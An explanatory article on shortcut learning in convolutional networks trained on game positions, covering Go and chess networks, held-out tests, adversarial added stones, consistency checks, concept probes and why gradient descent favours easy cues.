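# Shortcut learning in convolutional networks trained on game positions

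## Shortcuts, game boards and convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network finds patterns in a grid of numbers by applying the same small set of weights to every part of the grid. Such networks became the standard tool for photographs, and programmers also use them for games because a board position or a video-game screen is a grid too. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) dates this shift to 2013, when a simple network learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one.

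Shortcut learning is a fault that can underlie results like these. A network may pick good moves because it has learned the relation that makes them good, or because it has learned a surface pattern that usually accompanies that relation. The moves are the same in both cases until the network meets a position where the pattern and the relation don't occur together.

### What counts as a shortcut

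In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) classify the decision rules a network might learn by which tests they pass. Some rules fail even on the training examples. Others work on the training examples but fail on held-out examples from the same source, because the network has memorised its training examples, or overfitted. A shortcut works on both sets of examples but fails when an incidental regularity in the data is removed. The intended rule, the relation the designers wanted the network to learn, still works after the removal.

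A shortcut generalises, but not in the way its designers intended. It relies on a cue, a measurable pattern in the input that correlates with the right answer, such as grass in pictures of cows, or the texture of an animal's skin when the designers meant the network to use its shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended depends on the observer. This is less ambiguous in games, because the rules of Go determine which stones a move captures, regardless of what anyone expected of the network.

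Their toy experiment illustrates the definition. Each image is 200 by 200 pixels and contains one white star or moon, which the network has to name. In the 4,000 training images, every star lies in the top right or bottom left quarter and every moon in the top left or bottom right. At least three cues fit these images equally well: the shape, the quarter it lies in, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The experimenters then tested the network on 2,000 new images with the shapes placed anywhere on the canvas, which breaks the link between quarter and class but leaves the other two cues intact.

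The experiment used two networks. The first was fully connected, with three layers of 1,024 units, so each unit in the first layer had its own weight for every pixel. It classified all the training images correctly, but only 51.0% of the test images. This matches a rule that uses only the quarter, which would get about half of them right because half of the randomly placed stars land in a "star" quarter. The second network was convolutional, with three layers of 5×5 filters followed by a step that averages each filter's output over the whole canvas. It scored 100% on both sets.

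The images, labels and training objective were the same. Only the architecture differed, and that difference determined which of the available rules the model learned. Such an influence is called an inductive bias, which is anything in the architecture, input or training method that makes some solutions easier to reach than others.

The convolutional network's perfect score shows that it did not depend on location, but leaves open whether it learned shape. The test moved the shapes without resizing them, so a network that counted white pixels would also have passed, and averaging over the canvas is a convenient way to count them. Geirhos and colleagues themselves point out that randomising the size would expose a pixel counter.

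### A position as a stack of grids

In Go, Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, and stones never move. Stones of one colour that connect along the grid lines, but not diagonally, form a group, however long the chain. An empty point next to any stone in a group is a liberty of that group. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. The enemy stones come off first, so a player may place a stone where it has no liberty of its own if the move captures something. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins, after White receives a fixed bonus, the komi, for moving second.

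Here is a corner of a board, with the corner point at the top left. X stands for a black stone and O for a white one.

```
position     white stones    black stones

. X O .        0 0 1 0         0 1 0 0
X X O .        0 0 1 0         1 1 0 0
O O O .        1 1 1 0         0 0 0 0
. . . .        0 0 0 0         0 0 0 0
```

The three black stones form one group, and its only liberty is the corner point. If it is White's turn, White can play there and capture all three.

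The two grids on the right are feature planes, board-sized grids of numbers that the network receives as input. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 17 of them for the Go version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for several board games. Eight planes hold the stones of the player to move, and eight hold the opponent's, in the current position and the seven before it. The last plane has the same value at every point and gives the colour to play. Course notes from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, explain that the network needs the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position, and that it needs the colour because the board doesn't show komi, the points White receives for moving second.

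A position in this form is a raw game state, with no computed features. The grids don't mark the three black stones as one group or record that the group has a single liberty, so the network has to compute both facts. Most Go programs, however, add more complex planes such as liberty counts, according to *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022).

A game screen becomes a stack of planes in much the same way. A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so programmers stack several frames. The Atari network in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) receives the last 32 frames, each shrunk to 96×96 pixels, with one plane each for red, green and blue. It also receives the last 32 actions, each as a constant plane, because pressing a button in an Atari game may have no visible effect. None of these 128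 planes identifies which pixels are the player and which are a wall.

### What a convolution computes

A filter is a small grid of weights, usually 3×3 in game networks, with a separate set of weights for each input plane. The network places the filter over one part of the board, multiplies each number there by the weight covering it, adds up the products and a constant, and typically replaces a negative total with zero. It writes the result into a new grid, called a feature map, at the point under the filter's centre. It then moves the filter one point along and repeats the calculation.

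Suppose a filter has weight −1 on the four direct neighbours of its centre in both stone planes, weight 0 everywhere else, and a constant of 4. Its output is 4 minus the number of occupied neighbours, which should equal the number of empty points next to the centre. Over the black stone in the second row and second column of the diagram, it correctly gives 0. Over the black stone directly above, it gives 2 instead of 1, because the filter extends past the edge of the board. Networks commonly fill the missing places with zeros ("zero padding"), and a zero in the stone planes means an empty point. A second layer can correct the mistake because open board now has the value 4 in the feature map while the padding is still 0, so the layer can detect the edge.

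All the units of a feature map share one set of weights. A 3×3 filter over *b* planes has 9*b* + 1 parameters (Liskowski, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2017, *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks*), so a map over the 17 Go planes has 154. It would need about 2.2 million if each of its 361 units had its own weight for every input number. Sharing also means that a pattern learned in one place can be detected in another, since shifting the stones shifts the feature map by the same amount (except near the edge).

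Silver and colleagues argue that Go suits this design well because its rules are the same all over the board and define liberties through adjacent points. The point about adjacency holds better for single stones than for groups. The black stone in the second row and second column has no empty neighbour, yet it is safe as long as its group has a liberty, and in a long group that liberty may be on the far side of the board.

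Pooling replaces a block of neighbouring outputs by their average or their maximum. The star-and-moon network ended with global pooling, which does this over an entire feature map and discards the information about where a pattern occurred. Losing that information is a serious problem for a network that must output a point to play on. Liskowski and colleagues left pooling out of their Othello networks and used zero padding to keep every feature map at the full 8×8.

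Convolutional networks can learn to use location, so Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they say in a footnote that such a network could not take the location shortcut "by design". Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed a red and a green block on a black image and trained a four-layer convolutional network to identify which was on the left. In the training images, both blocks were near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when green was. The network had ordinary zero padding and ended in global pooling. It scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement but 8.4% when the experimenters swapped top and bottom, so it relied mostly on height.

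Convolutional networks can pick up information about location from the edges of an image. With ordinary padding, some of a filter's weights never fall on the outermost pixels, so the filter can learn to respond differently depending on a pattern's distance from the border. When Kayhan and van Gemert widened the padding until every weight passed over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both tests. In networks with many layers, the effect extends far from the border. ResNet-18, a common image network, could still tell two locations apart 128 pixels from the border.

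A Go network needs to detect the edge of the board, or it will miscount liberties as the filter above did, but the same information can also serve as an incidental cue. Kayhan and van Gemert similarly allow that location should count in classifying photographs if it really does separate the classes.

Convolution seems to reduce a network's reliance on location as a shortcut, but not eliminate it. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4×4 patch, whose position revealed the class, to images from four standard datasets, then tested without the patch. Accuracy fell for every architecture, least for convolutional networks, more for fully connected ones, and most for vision transformers, which compare all regions of an image with one another.

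### How far apart two stones can be

The part of the input that can affect a unit is its receptive field. After one layer of 3×3 filters this is a 3×3 square. Each unit in the second layer draws on a 3×3 block of first-layer units, and the outer ones reach one point further in every direction, so the square grows to 5×5. In general:

side of the receptive field after *L* layers = 2*L* + 1

This holds when the filter moves one point at a time; larger steps, or pooling between the layers, widen the field faster.

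Opposite corners of a 19×19 board are 18 points apart both across and down. After *L* layers of 3×3 filters, a unit reaches *L* points in each direction, so a stone in one corner can affect a unit in the opposite corner only after 18 layers. A unit at the centre covers the whole board after nine. Actual programs use well over 18 layers. The Chessprogramming wiki describes a network with one convolutional layer followed by 19 blocks of two layers each, all with 3×3 filters. After these 39 layers, a unit covers a 79×79 square, more than four times the width of a Go board.

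The formula gives only an upper limit on how far away a stone can be and still affect a unit. A signal from 18 points away has to pass through 18 successive filters, and it reaches the unit only if the weights in each one pass it on. Depth did help in Othello, where Liskowski and colleagues predicted 57.2% of expert moves with four convolutional layers, 59.2% with six and 60.5% with eight. Seven are enough to link opposite corners of an 8×8 board, and they found no gain beyond eight. The improvement may not come from the filters' greater reach, because the deeper networks also had more weights, and all the networks ended in fully connected layers that join every part of the board anyway.

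### Where the training signal comes from

The simplest way to train a game network is to have it predict expert moves. Liskowski and colleagues extracted nearly 6.9 million positions from 119,339 Othello games played in French tournaments, and paired each position with the move the player chose. The network gives every possible move a probability, and training raises the probability of the recorded move by minimising the sum of −log *p*(*y*|*x*) over the examples, where *x* is the position and *y* the expert's move. Even a perfect predictor would reach only 91.16% accuracy on this collection, because players sometimes chose different moves in identical positions. The held-out positions come from the same tournaments, so learning a habit of those players that has no bearing on winning helps the network predict moves as much in testing as in training.

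Self-play needs no experts. The system trains on games that it plays against itself, starting from random weights. AlphaZero's network has two outputs: a policy head, which gives probabilities **p** for the next move, and a value head, which gives a prediction *v* of the result. Before each move a tree search tries out continuations. It prefers moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to positions with high values, and that it has not yet tried often. The usual measure of its effort is visits, the number of positions it examines before a move, and AlphaZero ran 800 simulated lines of play per move in training. How often the search tried each move yields a new set of probabilities **π**, usually better than the network's own, and the end of the game yields the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues then adjust the weights to reduce

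(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the actual result. The second, a sum over all moves *a*, trains the policy head to match the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. Training for Go took 21 million games, all between two copies of much the same player, so a legal position that neither copy would steer towards may hardly occur in them.

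In most Atari work the signal is thinner still. The program presses buttons, and all it gets back is the change in score, the reward. In deep Q-learning, the family of methods behind the 2013 Atari result, the network estimates for each action *a* on screen *s* the total score still to come, *Q*(*s*, *a*). After each step, training moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the reward *r* just received plus the network's own estimate for the best action *a*′ on the next screen *s*′, with γ a little below 1 so that distant points count for less. No correct move ever enters the calculation. Anything on the screen that reliably precedes points will bring the error down, whether or not it has any part in producing them.

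## Why a good score does not show what was learned

Training reduces a network's error on recorded examples, and the usual tests measure much the same error on new ones. The result is a single number, such as the share of expert moves the network predicts or its rating against other players. A high score rules out any rule that fails on ordinary examples, but it can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if the two rarely give different answers on those examples, because the difference in score can be very small.

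### The agreement bound

Suppose the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer on a fraction *q* of the test cases. On those cases they are right together or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the remaining 1 − *q*. At the extreme, one rule is right on all the remaining cases and the other is wrong on all of them. Therefore

|accuracy of the intended rule − accuracy of the shortcut| ≤ 1 − *q*

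With *q* = 0.999 and 10,000 test positions, the two rules differ on at most 10 positions, which is less than the score varies by chance. If a network has a 55% chance of predicting the right move in each position, independently of the others, its number of correct answers has a standard error of √(10,000 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 50. Even if the shortcut reduced the number of correct answers by the full 10, the score would still be within its normal range. For a gap of 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors, the test would need nearly a million positions.

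Ten positions would be enough for someone who could run both rules on the same test set and examine each disagreement. In practice, there is only the network, with no copy of the intended rule to compare it with. Usually nobody knows what the intended rule would score, either. As with the Othello games, even a perfect predictor scores below 100%, by an amount that varies between collections of games.

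The bound guarantees that the two rules have similar scores when their agreement is high, but they can have equal scores without it, since each may be right where the other is wrong.

### Many networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much networks with equal scores can differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data.

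Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network in it. β is the rate at which infected people pass the disease on, and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β or *D* separately. A disease with β = 0.2 and *D* = 10 produces the same early curve as one with β = 1.1 and *D* = 1. At the peak, though, about 15% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with about 0.4% for the second. A program that fits the model to early counts will return one pair or another depending on where it starts its search.

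For the image experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On average, two of these networks gave different labels to 16% of the photographs. The agreement bound would therefore have allowed their scores to differ by up to 16 points, but the scores were almost identical.

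The networks' accuracies varied much more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. When the experimenters pixelated the photographs heavily, average accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the standard deviation across networks rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times its value on ordinary photographs. A network's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on altered ones.

These results do not identify a particular shortcut in any of the 50 networks. All of them did badly on pixelated images, so most of the fall from 75.9% must come from something they share, and the seed explains only the differences among their scores. But those differences are enough to show that the held-out score left much about these networks undetermined.

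A shortcut may score higher than the intended rule, rather than just matching it. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a network that ignored them could score lower on held-out images from the same source. Choosing the network with the best score would then favour the shortcut. Training a network to predict expert moves carries the same risk, since it rewards learning the players' habits.

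### What the game scores leave out

The first stage in building AlphaGo was a policy network that predicted human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server. Given only the stones and the recent moves, it predicted 55.7% of the moves in a held-out test. They found that small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger. But the accuracy score counts every miss equally, whether the network's move was as good as the expert's or immediately lost the game. It also weights every position equally, so a kind of position that occurs once in a thousand moves hardly affects it.

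A policy network that plays better on its own can work less well inside a tree search. Silver and colleagues took AlphaGo's policy network, which had been trained on human games, and trained it further through self-play. The new version won more than 80% of its games against the old one, but the old version worked better in AlphaGo's tree search. They suggest that this is because humans consider a varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore, while self-play concentrates on the single best move.

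Programmers usually express strength as an Elo rating, a scale on which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A gap of 230 points predicts that they will win 79% of games. Ratings are more sensitive to rare mistakes than move accuracy is, because one bad move can lose a game. A Go game lasts about 150 moves, so each side plays about 75. If a shortcut leads to a blunder in one position out of 1,000, about 7% of games will contain at least one. If the program loses all of those games and would otherwise have won half, its win rate falls to about 46%, a drop of about 25 Elo points. In a match of 1,000 games, that is a little over two standard errors.

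The calculation assumes that the awkward positions come up at a steady rate, but that rate depends on the opponents. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, which is strong evidence that it plays well in the positions that arise against those programs. If no opponent steers towards the positions where a shortcut fails, the rating won't reflect them. An opponent trained to find those positions can reach them in game after game. Researchers who study Nim accordingly distinguish a champion, who beats opponents, from an expert, who plays correctly in every position.

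Total reward, the usual score in video games, can also be high when a network relies on an incidental cue. In the standard Atari set-up, a program is scored on the screens its own actions lead to, in the same game it trained on, so the cue continues to help it earn points. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output, are one attempt to find out what the network relies on.

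### A failure that held-out data expose

The remaining common score is the error on the game result, the average of (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the result and *v* is the network's prediction. Measuring this error on held-out data did reveal a serious fault in AlphaGo.

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on complete human games. Each game supplied a few hundred positions, each differing from the last by a single stone and all labelled with the same result. The network could therefore lower its error by identifying the game and outputting its memorised result. Its error was 0.19 on the training set and 0.37 on the test set.

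The AlphaGo team then generated 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each. Because no two positions came from the same game, recognising a game no longer helped. The error was now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008. This smaller gap is the better evidence that memorisation had nearly stopped. The drop in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret, because the new test positions came from a program's games instead of human ones.

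The held-out test detected memorisation because memorised results are of no use in an unfamiliar game. It would have failed if the experimenters had put some positions from each game in the training set and others in the test set. The test would also miss a shortcut based on a regularity of Go games in general, because the regularity is present in both sets. Such a shortcut lowers the error on both, so the gap between them can stay at 0.008.

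Self-play adds another difficulty, because *z* records the result of a game between two particular players. If both copies of a program miss the same capture, the recorded winner may be the side that should have lost. A value network that makes the same mistake will then have a low error on that position, and more games between the same players would not correct the mistake.

### Adding stones that change nothing

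A more demanding test is to change the position in a way that should make no difference and check whether the output changes. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, by Lan, Zhang and colleagues, describes such a test for Go. The experimenters took positions from recorded games and added one or two "meaningless" stones without changing whose turn it was. Most such stones lie inside territory that one side already controls, and they added stones only in those areas.

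The experimenters used KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, with 800 visits to confirm that each added stone was meaningless. A stone could change KataGo's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. The program under test had to evaluate the original position correctly. It failed if its estimate for the altered board was wrong by at least 50 points, or if it chose a move that reduced the chance of winning by that much. Since KataGo was also one of the programs under test, it might have made the same mistakes when checking the stones, so the experimenters made its check include the best move from the original position.

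In one example, Black can kill a large white group by playing on the bottom edge. KataGo found this move with 50 visits. After the experimenters added one stone at the top of the board and one at the bottom, both far from the fight, KataGo played elsewhere to save four black stones and let the white group live.

Such failures were easy to find. The experimenters tested four programs on 99 games, some between professionals and others involving versions of AlphaGo. When a program used its network without search, two added stones were enough to produce a badly wrong estimate in at least 98% of games and a losing move in at least 92%. A game counted towards these percentages if the attack found at least one failure among the roughly 600,000 altered positions available, so they don't measure how often a randomly placed stone would cause a mistake.

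Search reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. In 19 self-play games, KataGo with 50 visits still made a badly wrong estimate in 58% and chose a losing move in 68%. (The paper's abstract instead gives 58% for losing moves.) Fifty visits is a small search, and the results for 1 to 50 visits suggest that a larger one would do better.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless, and accepted the rest after longer thought. They could also recognise every losing move that a network had chosen on its own, but only 70% of those chosen with search, because the search had already removed the most obvious blunders.

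Lan and colleagues identified the last move as a likely cue behind many of the wrong moves. The network's record of recent moves listed the added stones as the latest. In ordinary play, the last move is a good guide to where the next one belongs because players often reply nearby. A meaningless stone provides the same cue without a reason to reply nearby. In the example above, KataGo's network found the right move without search once the record showed a white stone near the fight as the last move.

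The experimenters then averaged the network's predictions over two orderings of the same moves. With one added stone, the number of games with a losing move fell from 16 of 19 to 11, and with two it fell from 19 to 17. Reliance on the last move therefore explains some of the failures, but most remained.

The results also show that robustness is only loosely related to playing strength. KataGo won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, another open-source program, when both used 800 visits. Its network resisted attacks on its choice of move better than Leela's did, but its estimates of who was winning were easier to upset. In NoGo, a related game where capturing is illegal, the experimenters used a network that had beaten a conventional search program in all 1,000 of their games. In half of the 20 self-play games they examined, they could add stones that led the network into a mistake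 the weaker program avoided.

### Evaluations that should agree

The added-stones test needs an examiner at least as reliable as the program under test, and for the strongest programs there may be none. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing a program's answers with one another. If the rules of a game imply that two positions have the same value, and a program gives them very different values, we can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong without knowing which one or what the true value is.

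They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays at a superhuman level, with 400 visits per position. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a discrepancy of 0.5 is a quarter of the whole scale. They checked four relations:

- Without pawns or castling, chess has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the value.
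- If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- The value should hardly change after the program's own recommended move.
- Exchanging White's and Black's situations should leave the value for the player to move as it was.

| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
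| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large discrepancies are rare, as one would expect of such a strong program, but some are severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

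The highest rate, for rotated boards, comes from artificial positions in which each side has a king and a few other pieces but no pawns. Such positions are rare in master games, so training would have done little to make the program handle them well. A convolutional network is also sensitive to rotation, because a filter that detects a horizontal pattern won't respond the same way to a vertical one. The other checks used positions from real games, so artificial positions can't explain the discrepancies in those checks.

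The very low rate for exchanged sides may be due more to how positions are encoded than to training. AlphaZero's chess network receives every position from the point of view of the player to move, so exchanging the sides leaves nearly all its input planes unchanged. If Leela's input follows the same design, its network receives nearly the same input for both positions.

Eight times as many search visits reduced the number of discrepancies only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest discrepancies so far. It found up to nine times as many failures. A low failure rate in a random sample is therefore a poor guide to what failures a determined opponent could find.

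Passing these consistency checks would not rule out a shortcut. A program that only counted pieces would give a position the same value when the board was rotated, and would also treat the two sides alike when they were exchanged. Consistency checks detect only shortcuts that violate the relation being tested, so the choice of relation matters a great deal.

### Probes for concepts

All the tests so far compare outputs. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activations, gives evidence about the computation that produces those outputs. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) to look for human chess concepts, ranging from whether a player has two bishops to the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gives a position.

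AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces 16,384 activations. For each concept and block, the researchers recorded the activations on up to 100,000 positions from human games and fitted a formula

predicted concept = **w** · **a** + *b*

where **a** holds the activations and **w** and *b* are the probe's own weights. For yes-or-no concepts they converted the result into a probability. A penalty on large weights drove most of them to zero, since a probe that was too flexible might work out the concept by itself instead of finding it in the network. They scored numerical concepts on held-out positions by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always gives the average.

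As training progressed, probes became able to recover many concepts from the network. After 64,000 training steps, *r*² for Stockfish's overall score exceeded 0.75 from the tenth block onwards. Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose from block to block. They still could not recover some concepts, especially ones that involve pawns.

These results need a baseline because the board already determines every concept, and the network can only put that information into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe directly on the input planes, and another to predict random numbers instead of a concept. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the input, so the network had partly computed them or something closely related.

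The words "closely related" matter because a probe is itself a classifier with a held-out score, so the agreement bound applies to it as well. If another property coincides with the concept in 99.9% of positions, a probe that detects this property will score within 0.1 percentage points of one that detects the concept. The researchers likewise note that testing on held-out positions confirms that such a confounding property still coincides with the concept, but can't distinguish the two.

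Researchers studying AlphaZero examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network takes the capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves it to the search that follows. Whatever the cause, the activations contained something that usually correlated with Stockfish's score but differed from it when a queen was under attack.

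Even a probe that reads exactly the right concept doesn't show that the network uses it, because the probe has its own weights and can read from parts of a layer that have no effect on the output. For example, one activation in a Go network could equal the number of liberties of a group, while every later layer gives that activation a weight of zero. A probe would predict the liberties perfectly, but deleting the activation wouldn't change the network's moves, which might depend entirely on a local pattern stored elsewhere.

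Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* by pairing probes with tests of play. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite sides of the board. One of their concepts was the bridge, a pair of a player's stones with two empty cells between them that both stones touch. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the stones by filling the other.

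For each of nine concepts, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without the pattern and trained probes to tell them apart. They then rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained control probes on the results. The rearranged boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. The researchers scored each concept by how much better its probe did than the control, and most of the patterns that connect stones scored high.

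The tests of play used 100 boards per concept, on which the program would lose unless it used the pattern. On a board with a bridge, for example, the opponent plays into one of the two empty cells, and only the other cell saves the game. By the end of training, the program could win with all the connecting patterns. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. In 25% of the tests, it wasted a move on a dead cell. The probes for these cells were weaker too. A wasted move doesn't change the result once the game is decided, so the win rate would not have shown this weakness.

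During training, play began to improve before probe accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the tree search found the right moves first and the network later learned to match it. A program with search can thus pass a test of play before its network represents the concept in a form a probe can read. They acknowledge that they did not show that misreading a pattern on a particular board leads to misplaying it there. Their network takes the board as a flat list of cells, with no convolution, so convolutional networks may not learn in the same order.

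*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge* and the Hex study both begin with concepts that people have already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead extracts candidate concepts from AlphaZero's activations. To check that a candidate carried useful information, the researchers tested whether they could teach it to another AI agent. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the concept has to improve something other than the probe. However, it does not show how much AlphaZero's own choice of move depends on the concept.

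Testing whether a network uses a concept to choose its move would require changing only that concept, which is hard to do on a chessboard. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a pinned queen, which can't move without exposing its king to check. Removing the queen so that the opponent can't capture it puts the king in check and changes several other concepts too. Researchers could instead alter the activations directly and see whether the move changes, but this may create a combination of activations that no real position produces, and the later layers' output may then be meaningless.

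## Why gradient descent takes up the easy cue first

When a shortcut and the intended rule agree on nearly every example, the training loss differs little between them, and so does a held-out score. Which one a network learns then depends on how training searches for a solution. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly that change lowers the loss, so the weights on the inputs that lower it fastest grow fastest.

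### Two inputs that always agree

Logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, is enough to show the effect. Each example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two inputs. One input is the true feature, which equals *y*. The other is a cue, which equals *a*·*y* and so always agrees with the label. The model adds *w*₁ times the true feature to *w*₂ times the cue and answers with the sign of the total. Multiplying the total by *y* gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is right:

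*m* = *w*₁ + *a* *w*₂

The loss on each example is log(1 + exp(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin. With a learning rate of η, one step of gradient descent adds η*g* to *w*₁ and *a*η*g* to *w*₂, where *g* = 1/(1 + exp(*m*)). *g* starts at ½ and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

Both weights start at zero, so *w*₂ equals *a* times *w*₁ throughout training. The margin is therefore *w*₁ + *a*²*w*₁, and the cue's share of it is *a*²/(*a*² + 1), which is 90% when *a* = 3.

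If we reverse the cue, the margin becomes *w*₁ − 9*w*₁ = −8*w*₁, so every answer is wrong. The model fails even though one of its inputs is the correct answer and has a positive weight. If we set the cue to zero instead, the margin is *w*₁ and every answer is right, so testing only with the cue blanked out would not reveal the problem.

Gradient descent learns the cue first only because its values are larger, since the cue predicts the labels no better than the true feature does. Nine copies of a cue, each the same size as the true feature, have the same effect as a single cue three times as large. This may partly explain why a background that fills much of a photograph is such a strong cue.

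### A few exceptions

Suppose the cue has the wrong sign in a fraction ε of the training examples. The margin is still *w*₁ + *a* *w*₂ on ordinary examples, but *w*₁ − *a* *w*₂ on the exceptions. For weights of a given overall size, the smallest margin is largest when *w*₂ = 0, so the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight, however rare the exceptions are.

Gradient descent does head towards this solution, but very slowly. Late in training, the ordinary examples push *w*₂ up in proportion to (1 − ε) exp(−*w*₁ − *a* *w*₂), while the exceptions push it down in proportion to ε exp(−*w*₁ + *a* *w*₂). The two balance when

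*a* *w*₂ = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε)

When 1% of examples are exceptions to the cue, the cue's contribution settles at about 2.3. Its share of the margin still declines, because *w*₁ keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of steps.

With *a* = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, the model gets all the ordinary examples right after one step, but takes roughly 1,500 steps to get the exceptions right. After a million steps, the cue still supplies 19% of the margin on ordinary examples. Halving that share would take about 200,000 times as many steps. If only 0.1% of the examples were exceptions, the model would take more than ten times as many steps to get them right.

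The balance point doesn't depend on *a*, so the size of the cue affects how quickly this model takes it up, but not how much it contributes in the end. Without exceptions there is no balance point, and the cue's early advantage is permanent.

### Where the idea came from

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple features even when more complex ones are also useful. They made each image by joining a handwritten digit from MNIST to a vehicle from CIFAR, two standard image collections. Images in one class paired a 0 with a car and images in the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

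In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports that the predictions of every network they trained depended entirely on the digit, so replacing the vehicle made no difference. Larger networks, standard regularisation, ensembles and adversarial training (training on deliberately disturbed images) did not change this reliance on the digit.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) described a mechanism behind this, which they called gradient starvation. Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example produces almost no gradient, so the network learns little else from it. In the two-input model, the shared factor *g* has this effect. At a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps on the true feature alone would raise *w*₁ to 6.9. With a cue three times as large that always agrees with the true feature, *w*₁ reaches only 0.92,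 because the cue has already made the margin large. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty that evens out the competition between features, but Yunis notes that the penalty requires data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) emphasise the role of the loss in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*. Cross-entropy, whose two-class version is the loss above, keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the answer is right. For weights with a total length of 1, the true feature alone gives a margin of 1, but combining it with the cue in the proportion 1 to 3 gives √10, or about 3.2. The cue therefore lowers the loss even though it adds no information. They propose using losses that favour equal margins across examples. Including exceptions to the cue in the training data doesn't always solve the problem, because a model with many other inputs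 can memorise incidental details of the few exceptions and still use the cue for everything else.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) distinguished a cue's predictivity, which is how often it agrees with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the two-input model, ε determines the cue's predictivity and *a* determines its availability. A network can rely more on the less predictive of two cues if that cue is available enough.

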